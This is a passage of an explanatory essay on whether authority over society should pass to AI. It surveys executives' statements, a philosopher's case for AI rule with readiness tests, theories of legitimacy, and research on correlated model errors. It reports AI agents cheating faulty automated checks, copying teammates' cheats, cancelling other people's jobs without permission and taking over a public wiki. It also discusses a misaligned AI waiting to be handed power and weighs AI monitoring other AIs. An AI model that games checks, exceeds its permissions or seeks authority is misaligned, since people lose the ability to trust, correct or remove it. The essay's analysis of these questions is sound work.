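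In public, most leaders of AI companies who addressed the subject in November rejected handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic by writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Mills reports. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

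Musk is less hopeful. He has said for over a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". But Mills notes that Musk has also backed technology to connect brains with computers so that people can keep up. Politicians have begun to comment too. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

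Ball's rejection is the most fully argued. He told his Harvard audience that he despised the silent consensus, and that it had already led to a poor prediction. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thinks people who hold this view would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is if they had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today. He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and complains that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future".

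The employment record is good evidence that AI displaces workers more slowly than many people feared, but it is much weaker evidence about who will govern. Asimov's officials all kept their jobs while the Machines ran the economy. Ball also concedes that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, many of liberalism's basic principles "may well have to go out the window".

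### Amodei's distinction between governing and automating

Dario Amodei replied to the Axios report on the day it appeared, saying that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He opposes handing government to AI but has more mixed views on letting it carry out particular tasks. He thinks giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write whole pieces of software is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

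This distinction is close to the one between an executor and a ruler. For example, a hospital that lets AI design a drug has not given it power over anyone, as long as a regulator can refuse to approve the drug and a patient can refuse to take it.

Mills lists several earlier remarks by Amodei about cases that are harder to classify. In February 2026, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. Choosing a target is a task, but using force is also a central power of a state. In 2024, he suggested that AI might come to lead university research and give orders to human scientists. That resembles an ordinary job with an AI as the boss, as long as the scientists can resign and the university can replace the AI.

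His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", also from 2024, goes further and describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and an AI that did it without human approval would hold authority over nearly everyone's life. But Amodei offered this as one possibility among others and wrote that the AI might derive its judgments from human values.

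Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) similarly reads the 2024 essay as describing a future in which loving, paternalistic machines do everything essential. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the denial, saying that it matches Amodei's other public statements and has been his consistent view.

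Amodei's statements about what he wants support Mowshowitz. Amodei has denied the report, and he has also said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where an AI would decide better. Someone committed to handing power to AI would have little reason to say that. Williams has a stronger case about where Amodei's plans would lead, because someone can sincerely oppose government by AI and still help to build an economy that leaves elected ministers very little to decide.

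Statements by Amodei's colleagues do not show what he thinks either. Brown expects a handoff, while Jan Leike, an alignment researcher also at Anthropic, has disavowed handover. Critics cite an old Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates it to 2023, doubts that it had full corporate approval, and points out that the words are not Amodei's. The slide suggests that someone at the company was comfortable with the idea, or at least with joking about it.

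An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This training would make it harder for an AI to seize power, but it would do nothing to stop people from giving an AI power voluntarily. People may even trust an AI with power more readily if they know it is obedient.

Commercial motives are a reason for caution about everyone's statements. Anthropic had gone public the week before Amodei's reply, and on the day he replied its shares fell below their initial price. He accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they praise human agency without making their products any different. Mowshowitz suspects that what the Axios report says about "top AI executives" is largely a line of argument from OpenAI.

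### Whether the opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz also dislikes handing authority over to AI, but he complains that almost nobody who rejects the idea has a better plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative suggested is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He thinks most company leaders have no better solution but understand that people don't want a handover, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope someone will work out the details later.

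Competition is the simplest reason to expect instability. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other requires a person to approve each decision and grows by 5 per cent. After fifteen years the first company is twice as large, and the second has probably either copied it or lost its investors. The same could happen between two countries. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but organisations keep giving more of themselves to the machines because this has been the best predictor of success for decades.

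The growth figures assume that human approval halves growth, which may be far too pessimistic. Customers might also pay more to deal with a company if a person can be held responsible for what it does. A law requiring human approval in both companies would remove the advantage, but only within the country that could enforce it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has one of the more developed alternatives, in which humans remain in control. He wants people to use AI to monitor other AIs, and he wants aligned systems to stay so far ahead of misaligned ones that the latter are too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that on the present path this would fail and people would quickly lose control. Mowshowitz replies that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one. Altman and Brockman attempt such a cap by proposing that companies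 agree on limits to AI's abilities.

Parekh expects a different outcome, in which billions of AIs work for eight billion people and no one system rules. This would avoid a single point of failure if the AIs differed from one another and were not mostly copies of a few companies' models. But it leaves open who would stop a dangerous AI, or a person using one. If the police needed an AI more powerful than all the others to do that, the world would again depend on one system.

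Mowshowitz's criticism of the slogans is fair, but it also applies to the exception he makes for an agreement not to build superintelligence. Every country would have a reason to break such an agreement, as he would presumably admit, so it is not obviously more stable than Barak's plan. Handing authority to AI has no better claim to stability until someone can show that the AI is aligned. A handover would certainly be hard to reverse, but that is no advantage if the AI rules badly.

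An alternative to handover can be worth trying even if it does not last. If monitoring and limits kept people in control for twenty years before breaking down, people could use that time to improve alignment, test AI in less important jobs, and find out what voters wanted. The main danger is that they would grow dependent on AI during that time. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, is worried that this has begun inside the AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo wants governments to get regular reports on how much of the companies' work AI now does without people.

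## The argument that the better decision-maker should decide

Many people who expect a handover regret it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a good thing, because AI could become much better than people at making decisions. In numbered steps, his argument is:

1. AI can surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed.
2. Some future decisions will be so important that a mistake could waste most of what the future might hold.
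3. People who merely consult AI will still make many of these mistakes.
4. Whoever would make a high-stakes decision best should make it.
5. So AI should make most high-stakes decisions once it is good enough.

He expects AI to be virtuous because developers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution had no such aim. He therefore sees no comparable limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could be. Its intelligence would help stop small groups from destroying civilisations, and its speed would matter if threats developed faster than anyone could react.

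He guesses how much value mistakes could lose by comparing three kinds of future. In the best, the world pursues the right values, whatever they are. A world that follows a compromise among reasonable moral theories would probably have less than a tenth of that value. A world like today's, in which nobody aims at any particular set of values, would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value. On these guesses, continued human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value. Much of the loss would come from people never creating happy beings, most of them digital. Someone who does not count that as a loss can ignore these figures and still want to prevent a vaccine from killing three million people.

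Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice would be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He expects that most voters would not care if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously.

Critics reply that being better at deciding does not give anyone the right to decide. The argument also depends on claims about what AI can do and what people can find out about it. These claims matter even to someone willing to obey the best decision-maker.

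### The readiness tests

Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI to pass six tests before it makes most high-stakes decisions.

| Test | What he would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden plans, either from good behaviour when it could have misbehaved or from study of its internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, with professional philosophers judging whether it is better than the best of them |
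| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | A small lead over people for some important decisions, and an immense one for most of them |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI |

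An AI that met all these demanding conditions would be a far better candidate for power than most human rulers have been, but two of the conditions conflict. The alignment test establishes what an AI values now, while the lock-in test requires it to be willing to change those values later. An AI could pass both, take power, and then reason its way to values that its examiners would have rejected.

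Bentham's Bulldog accepts this possibility because he thinks that good reasoning leads towards better values and that human values will drift anyway. If the handover comes early, he would also like a legal process for people to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention. This would help only if the AI still obeyed the law after its other views had changed. He discussed whether a handover should be reversible in an interview with Forethought, the research organisation that published his essay.

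### A critic of democracy who rejects AI lawmakers

Ognjen Arandjelović, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, made an earlier case for competence over equal votes in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*. He argues that researchers should stop asking how AI can protect democracy and ask how AI could help replace democracy peacefully. He thinks good political judgement requires knowledge of history, economics, statistics, philosophy and much else, and that most people do not know enough about any of them. He notes that nobody proposes a popular vote on which drugs are safe, although the result affects everyone. He would make the right to vote depend on intelligence and knowledge, and insists that losing the vote would not make anyone less valuable as a person.

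He wants a mixed constitution in which voters decide some matters, bodies chosen for their ability decide others, and perhaps randomly selected citizens decide the rest. AI would mainly help people imagine such systems. For example, people could play games in which they try to pass laws in differently designed parliaments full of AI-controlled members.

However, Arandjelović says that proposals to let AI make laws "should be firmly rejected", at least while AI is not sentient. He grants that AI already knows more than people in many specialist fields. But every political decision involves value judgements, and he believes that nobody can formalise these even in principle, partly because people's beliefs are inconsistent.

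This objection works better against a machine that follows written rules than against current AI, which learns from human writing and can discuss a moral dilemma without a formula for solving it, as human legislators do. Still, Arandjelović shows that someone can believe the competent should govern while denying that AI has the relevant competence. He also keeps a safeguard that would let members of the public call a referendum to suspend the normal government.

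### From checkable answers to values

The best evidence of AI's ability comes from questions whose answers people can check, such as whether a proof is valid or a forecast came true. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers whether this ability would carry over to moral questions. He gives "maybe 60%" odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they could not, he expects AIs to get closer to the right answers than people do. He thinks the models he has used answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

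He has some reason for hope. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but the general intelligence it produced also lets them do philosophy. AI might likewise become able to do philosophy without being selected for it. An AI could also avoid some known human biases, such as caring hardly more about a million deaths than about a thousand because nobody can picture either.

One of his proposals is that human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever they conclude, and that developers use the grades to improve them. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. He thinks this could work because recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. But if each generation has a 90 per cent chance of rewarding better reasoning rather than more persuasive reasoning, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is only 35 per cent. A later generation might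 correct an earlier mistake, unless it had been trained to treat that mistake as good reasoning.

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would build several superintelligences with different ways of reasoning, some trusting intuition more and others preferring simple theories. They would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask that one the moral questions.

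The vaccine case shows how this plan could fail. Suppose two AIs predict, correctly, that the virus would save 30,000 lives a year at home and kill three million people in a neighbouring country. One counts foreigners' lives equally and advises against releasing the virus, while the other serves only its own country's citizens and advises releasing it. Their forecasts are identical, so people couldn't tell from even a long record of accuracy which one to trust. Bentham's Bulldog admits that reasoning well may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions.

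A ruler would also face questions that past practice doesn't answer. The essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts to new situations, which AIs will have to do often. For example, doctors ask each patient for consent, but a self-spreading vaccine also immunises people no doctor has asked. An AI would have to decide what consent means in that case, and people who agree about every ordinary medical case may disagree about this one.

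Disagreements about values matter much less for catastrophes that nearly everyone wants to avoid. If the virus would kill three million of the voters themselves, an AI needs only to forecast well and pursue what they want. The argument for giving AI authority is therefore most convincing for a narrow class of disasters and least convincing for the questions about digital minds and distant galaxies that make up most of what Bentham's Bulldog says is at stake.

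### Finding out what an AI wants

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving power to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad. He expects people to learn fairly soon after building advanced AI whether it is aligned. One of his reasons is that a misaligned superintelligence might well be able to kill or disempower everyone, so if people are still alive and in charge long afterwards, the AI is probably aligned.

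That inference assumes a misaligned AI would act as soon as it could. If it expected people to give it power voluntarily, waiting would be safer for it than fighting, and people could learn very little from its good behaviour before the handover. Studying its internal workings could help, because they may be harder for it to disguise than its conduct. He thinks these methods are improving, but he does not say that anyone can yet read an AI's motives reliably.

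Recent experiments show that an AI's conduct can depend heavily on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were told not to cheat, but their programming problems had a faulty automatic check that honest work could not pass. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The model and instructions were the same in both cases, so a test of single agents would have missed most of the problem.

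Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. It followed the rule every time, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty check instead of copying the cheat. This is good evidence that developers can build more trustworthy systems. But 84 cases without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 3.5 per cent, and Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

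AI agents have also acted outside their instructions in the real world. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions two incidents from 2026, one at the AI platform Hugging Face and one in which a group of agents took over a public wiki. These incidents show that a system can seem fit for a job when its developers release it and then behave in ways they did not intend, though they don't show that AI wants to rule. A company can withdraw such a system, which would not be possible if the system were ruling and had the power to refuse.

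### Speed and the human veto

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. A system that detects a dangerous virus in a laboratory's air might have seconds to seal the doors. But a parliament can decide beforehand whether the doors should close, for how long, and who may open them. The AI then carries out a delegated task, and people can change its instructions the next day.

People can also supervise fast decisions without approving each one. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and inspectors check 100 at random. If one per cent are bad, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one on the first day, and they will almost certainly find one within a week. If only one of the 10,000 is bad, but it releases a virus, they have a one per cent chance of finding it, and even then it would be too late. Inspection therefore suits frequent, reversible decisions,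 but the law would have to forbid the AI to make rare, irreversible ones alone.

Delegation works badly if nobody foresaw the emergency. An AI allowed only to seal laboratories could not respond to an unfamiliar weapon, and a rule to stop everything and wait for people would not help if stopping was itself deadly. Bentham's Bulldog is right that such an emergency could arise. But a government can give an AI temporary powers for one kind of threat without also letting it decide on taxes, schools and future elections.

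He also argues that if AIs make better decisions, a human veto will usually make things worse. Giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's play. But everybody knows that Carlsen is trying to win, and a veto is useful when people are unsure what the decision-maker is trying to do.

Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, in which case it will make a decision that kills three million people. If it is sound, people with a veto would mistakenly block good decisions, and 100,000 people would die as a result. A veto that always stopped the disaster would save 150,000 lives on average and cause 95,000 deaths, so it would do more good than harm. If people recognised the disaster only half the time, the veto would save only 75,000 lives on average and do more harm than good. The value of a human veto therefore depends on whether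 people can still judge what the AI proposes, and they might not be able to if the AI is far superior to them.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Supporters of giving AI more authority often compare it to a self-driving car. According to Mills, they argue that once statistics show such cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all.

The comparison works well for tasks that recur. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, or about ten per billion. Self-driving cars that were no safer would have only about a one per cent chance of causing three or fewer deaths over a billion miles. Each extra mile adds evidence, everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and the manufacturer can recall a faulty model. An AI that adjusts insulin doses or operates flood barriers could build a record in the same way.

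A ruler's most important decisions are too rare for a track record to show how well it makes them. In the invented comparison of two rulers, the democracy had a 0.1 per cent chance of an irreversible error each year. At that rate, an AI would have to govern for about 3,000 country-years without such an error before its record showed, by the usual statistical standard, that it was any safer. A hundred countries could collect that evidence in thirty years, but they would have to hand over power first. If they all used the same model, their records would not be independent, because one hidden fault could ruin all of them at once, even after thirty years without an error.

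The AI's record on smaller matters would still be some evidence of how well it would decide larger ones. An AI that had managed epidemics well in twenty provinces would deserve more trust to manage one in another province. But success in ordinary conditions is weaker evidence of how it would handle a crisis, and running a company well, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, shows little about how an AI would use an army.

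Passengers also choose a self-driving car's destination. Similarly, people who vote on war or taxes mostly disagree about which goals to pursue, and statistics about safe driving cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Why copies of one model are not independent judges

In a government run by AI, having several AIs check each other's work provides less protection if they are all copies of one model. Suppose one AI drafts a policy, a second audits it and a third hears legal challenges. If the first has a blind spot about self-spreading viruses, its copies have it as well. Identical copies given the same information come close to casting one vote, so Condorcet's jury theorem gives no support to such a panel.

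Models from different companies are better, though less so than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the majority was right 72 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94 per cent. Kohli measures a panel's independence with a standard formula:

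Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. If the judges are perfect copies of each other, r is 1 and the panel is equivalent to one vote, whatever its size.

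Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found even stronger correlations in forecasting. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The crowd of human forecasters was also considerably more accurate than any of the models. The models are now old, so this accuracy gap is weak evidence about who forecasts better today, but the likely causes of their shared errors, such as similar training data, remain.

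Some of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if all models get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, they will agree more often than chance predicts even if nothing connects them. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping questions by how much 100 people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 per cent of the lost accuracy, or 14 per cent with finer groups. The adjustment is imperfect, because a question that is hard for a model may be easy for people. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models, but the "correct" answers were the majority view of those same people, so a misconception that most of them shared would not have counted as an error.

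Agreement among advisers is less reassuring when their errors are correlated. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, observe that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone on it is right or everyone is wrong. When five independent advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time all agree, they are right 99.9 per cent of the time. Five identical copies of one such adviser always agree, so they are still right only 80 per cent of the time. In Kohli's experiment, the nine models were wrong on 9 per cent of the questions where they were unanimous.

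Complete agreement among many advisers is a reason for suspicion. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest in 61 per cent of cases, even though the majority is almost never wrong.

This weakens one of the safeguards Bentham's Bulldog proposes against a company building an AI to serve itself. He suggests that governments hand over power only if the leading models from several companies agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. That would make it harder for one company to insert its own interests, but it would protect much less against a mistake that all the models had learned from the same sources.

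A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. This supports the claim that people should follow the best decision-maker rather than a majority of worse ones, provided they know which one is best. The researchers could identify the best model because they had the correct answers, which nobody has for a decision about a new virus. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but without the answers nobody could tell which one to believe.

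Small differences can still help copies to coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model shared limited resources and tended to crowd onto the same choice. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs, out of eight, from 6.00 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Google's Gemini, but did not change a third model's choices. Different numbers can spread agents over several options, but they give the agents no evidence that a belief they all share is false.

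If copies of one AI govern every country, a single mistake can harm everyone at once. Suppose each of 200 countries has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting a ruinous government. On average ten will get one, and the other 190 can take in refugees and show what works. If copies of one AI govern all 200 and the model has a 5 per cent chance of being ruinous, the average is still ten, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every country is ruined and none can help. Copies do have the advantage that engineers who find a fault can correct it everywhere, if the AI does not prevent it.

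### One agent for everyone

One drawback of independence is that separate decision-makers can get in one another's way. Paliskara and colleagues measured this in 77 simulated scenarios in which several people wanted a share of something scarce. In some runs, one AI agent, called the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models they tested.

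| What people shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for changes to software | Value of accepted changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic, with facts arriving in pieces | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |
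| A group order or booking | One person's specific request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | |

Separate agents failed differently in each setting. With the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the person's request nearly always went to the booking agent, but that agent often committed to a booking before the request arrived.

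This is evidence for central decision-making. If billions of AIs each served one person, as some opponents of handover hope, they could waste a great deal or fail to deal with a shared danger. But the experiments do not compare AI with people, because every decision-maker in them was an AI. The coordinator also had no power of its own, since the researchers set its task and could have switched it off at any point.

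A higher total can also hide harm to individuals. In the computing setting, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A ruler judged only by the total would therefore have a reason to take from people without their permission.

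Changing how the teams worked also improved their results a lot. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent, though similar instructions might well have helped the coordinator too. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent to the Claude teams. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only give advice, which each person's agent was free to ignore. Both versions beat the team without a lead at every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, even the one that could only advise did better than the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though not in teams of sixteen.

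## Whether people have a right to decide, even wrongly

Now suppose the AI in the vaccine example has sound goals and a correct forecast, and the voters are still about to cause three million deaths. Whether the AI may stop them depends on its legitimacy, meaning its right to rule rather than its ability to rule well. Philosophers disagree about what a ruler needs besides ability, and on one well-known theory a reliable AI might already have most of it.

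### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims: some political questions have right answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore be in charge. Estlund grants the first two claims but denies that the third follows, replying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

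Governments back their laws with force, so Estlund thinks they owe the people they coerce a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, and a devout farmer and a secular economist may never agree on whose judgement to obey. An AI that had made a thousand correct forecasts in public would have a stronger claim to be obeyed than any human sage, because people of every outlook can see whether a forecast came true. But the farmer and the economist could both believe the same forecast of deaths and still each want an AI that shared their own view of what to do.

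The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made a similar distinction in a 2016 case that Rost discusses. It ruled that judges could use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and only with warnings about the program's limits. Keeping the judge in charge was easy in this case, since later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Judges would find it much harder to overrule a program that was right 95% of the time.

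Estlund thinks that authority can exist without an election. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders passengers to help the injured. He holds that they must obey her even though they never agreed to, because it would be wrong to refuse to agree. An AI that detected a failing dam and ordered an evacuation might have the same kind of authority, but only until everyone was safe.

Estlund's defence of democracy also requires voters to do better than a random choice would. If the biases Caplan describes made voters do worse than random on some class of questions, they would have a weaker claim under Estlund's theory to decide those questions.

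### Equal standing and understandable reasons

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, starts *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what those interests are, and their judgments tend to favour their own background. He concludes that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves, which it does by giving each of them an equal say when they disagree. A ruler who weighed everyone's interests perfectly but secretly would not meet this requirement.

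One might reply that rule by AI would be equal too, since a banker and a cleaner would both have to obey the same machine. The machine would also lack the class interests that make Christiano suspicious of human guardians. But somebody has to choose the machine's values, and those people would have far more say than anyone else. Rost adds that even if the machine treated citizens as equals, its mind might be so far beyond theirs that they couldn't tell.

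In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to blind deference, by which she means having to do whatever others decide with no way of checking or influencing the decision. A patient who can question a doctor and go elsewhere is not deferring blindly. Lafont thinks people who must defer blindly are no longer governing themselves. She also doubts that blind deference works, because most policies need the cooperation of people who believe in them. An AI that blocked the vaccine without persuading anyone would leave 60 per cent of voters believing that a machine was letting children die, and one of them might release the virus anyway.

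Lafont does not want the losing side in a vote to defer blindly to the majority either. She defends constitutional courts partly because any citizen can go to one and demand reasons.

An AI could meet her objection by explaining itself, provided that people could follow the explanation. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which researchers lack the tools to read, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even if they saw every step. Better tools might solve the first problem. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that people can follow. That seems too pessimistic for many decisions. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a student can check in an afternoon, and an AI might find an argument against the vaccine that a virologist could check in a week.

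Philip Pettit's theory of freedom poses a problem even for rule by an AI that explains itself and governs well. For Pettit, people are free when no one has uncontrolled power to interfere with them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. By this standard, even a perfectly kind AI dominates people who cannot contest what it does. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if people really ought to keep control, an AI better than them at moral reasoning would probably realise this and act accordingly. Perhaps it would, but people would then have their freedom by the AI's permission, which is what Pettit objects to.

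### The service conception of authority

Rost thinks the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception". In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an authority is legitimate for people who would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they followed its directives than if they judged for themselves. He thinks they should then let the directive replace their own judgement instead of weighing it as one more opinion.

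Deferring to an AI is attractive if it is much more accurate than voters. Suppose an AI is right on 97 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a voter is right on 55 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 45 per cent of questions, and the AI will be right in about 96 per cent of those cases. A voter who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would gain nothing from having it.

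Under Raz's theory, though, authority can vary by subject. A pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about drugs but good reason to defer about traffic. An AI could therefore qualify for authority over epidemics but not over schools. Raz also excluded matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, such as whom to marry. An AI could qualify to make a whole people's laws only if making laws is more like choosing a drug than choosing a spouse, and Raz's theory does not settle whether it is.

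People must also be able to check that the authority is serving them. They can check a central bank, Rost notes, because anyone can see whether inflation met its target. A far more capable AI might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it might shape the measures people used to judge it.

This problem is particularly bad for an AI with a veto. If it blocks the vaccine, nobody will learn whether the virus would have regained its strength. After twenty vetoes and no disasters, its record would look the same whether all twenty projects were dangerous or none was. The AI would have to earn its reputation another way, such as by predicting how viruses will behave in sealed laboratories.

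### A right to competent government

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to be subject to the decisions of incompetent voters. If a jury ignored the evidence, or convicted a defendant because it disliked his face, hardly anyone would say that he owed the verdict any respect. Brennan argues that elections also impose high-stakes decisions on innocent people, so whoever makes those decisions must make them competently and in good faith. This avoids Estlund's objection that knowledge does not entitle anyone to rule, because Brennan claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people power.

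Brennan discusses a council of competent citizens that can veto laws but not make them. An AI with a veto would do the same job. Rost describes a superintelligent ruler as Brennan's argument "carried to its logical extreme".

If the AI is competent and the voters are not, Brennan's principle supports blocking the vaccine. It is less useful for choosing a permanent ruler. A defendant's right not to be tried by a drunken jury does not oblige him to accept whichever passer-by would judge his case best. If people have a right to competent government, it also applies when an AI governs. An AI that ruled well for thirty years and then began to make bad mistakes would violate that right, and people could enforce it only if they had kept a way to remove the AI.

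Scott Alexander treats the state as a service provider that people may automate like any other. This is plausible for much of what a state does. Few people care whether a human issues their passport, as long as it comes on time and they can complain if it doesn't. But customers can leave a bad bank much more easily than they can leave a country, and banks don't imprison people. The comparison also makes citizens the customers, who choose what to order and can dismiss the provider. If the comparison holds, it justifies automating the civil service while keeping elections.

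### Minds that do not exist yet

Bentham's Bulldog applies the complaint about disenfranchisement to rule by humans alone. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, which run on computers, and cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as humans. If only humans rule, these beings will have no say, and many of them may suffer terribly. He would give them political rights, which he considers squarely within the liberal tradition, and their numbers would eventually let them make nearly every decision.

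If digital minds can suffer, ignoring them would be a terrible wrong, and people have a long record of ignoring those who differ from them. Americans also appear to be growing less concerned about AI welfare. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports a survey of 1,344 American adults in November 2026. The share saying sentient AIs deserve respect had fallen from 75 to 64 per cent since 2021, and support for standards to protect their welfare had fallen from 59 to 51 per cent.

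In the same survey, 69 per cent of respondents supported a ban on creating sentient AI. A country that enforced such a ban would have no digital minds to disenfranchise, though Bentham's Bulldog would regret their absence. His argument is much stronger against people who create digital minds and then give them no rights.

Even then, it supports letting many digital minds vote, which is different from letting one AI rule. An AI ruler might represent other digital minds no better than a king represents his subjects. Digital voters, unlike human ones, could also be copied quickly. In a country with fifty million human voters, a company could gain a majority within days by copying one loyal digital citizen sixty million times. A workable system would need limits on copying, or fractional votes for copies, and someone would have to set those rules before the copies could vote on them.

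Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise. Humans would keep complete control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, since few have plans for anything beyond the solar system. But humans would still make the decisions that could lead to catastrophe on Earth, including the vaccine vote. Accepting this compromise would mean giving up the argument that an AI should rule people to protect them from their own mistakes.

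### What a majority may do to other people

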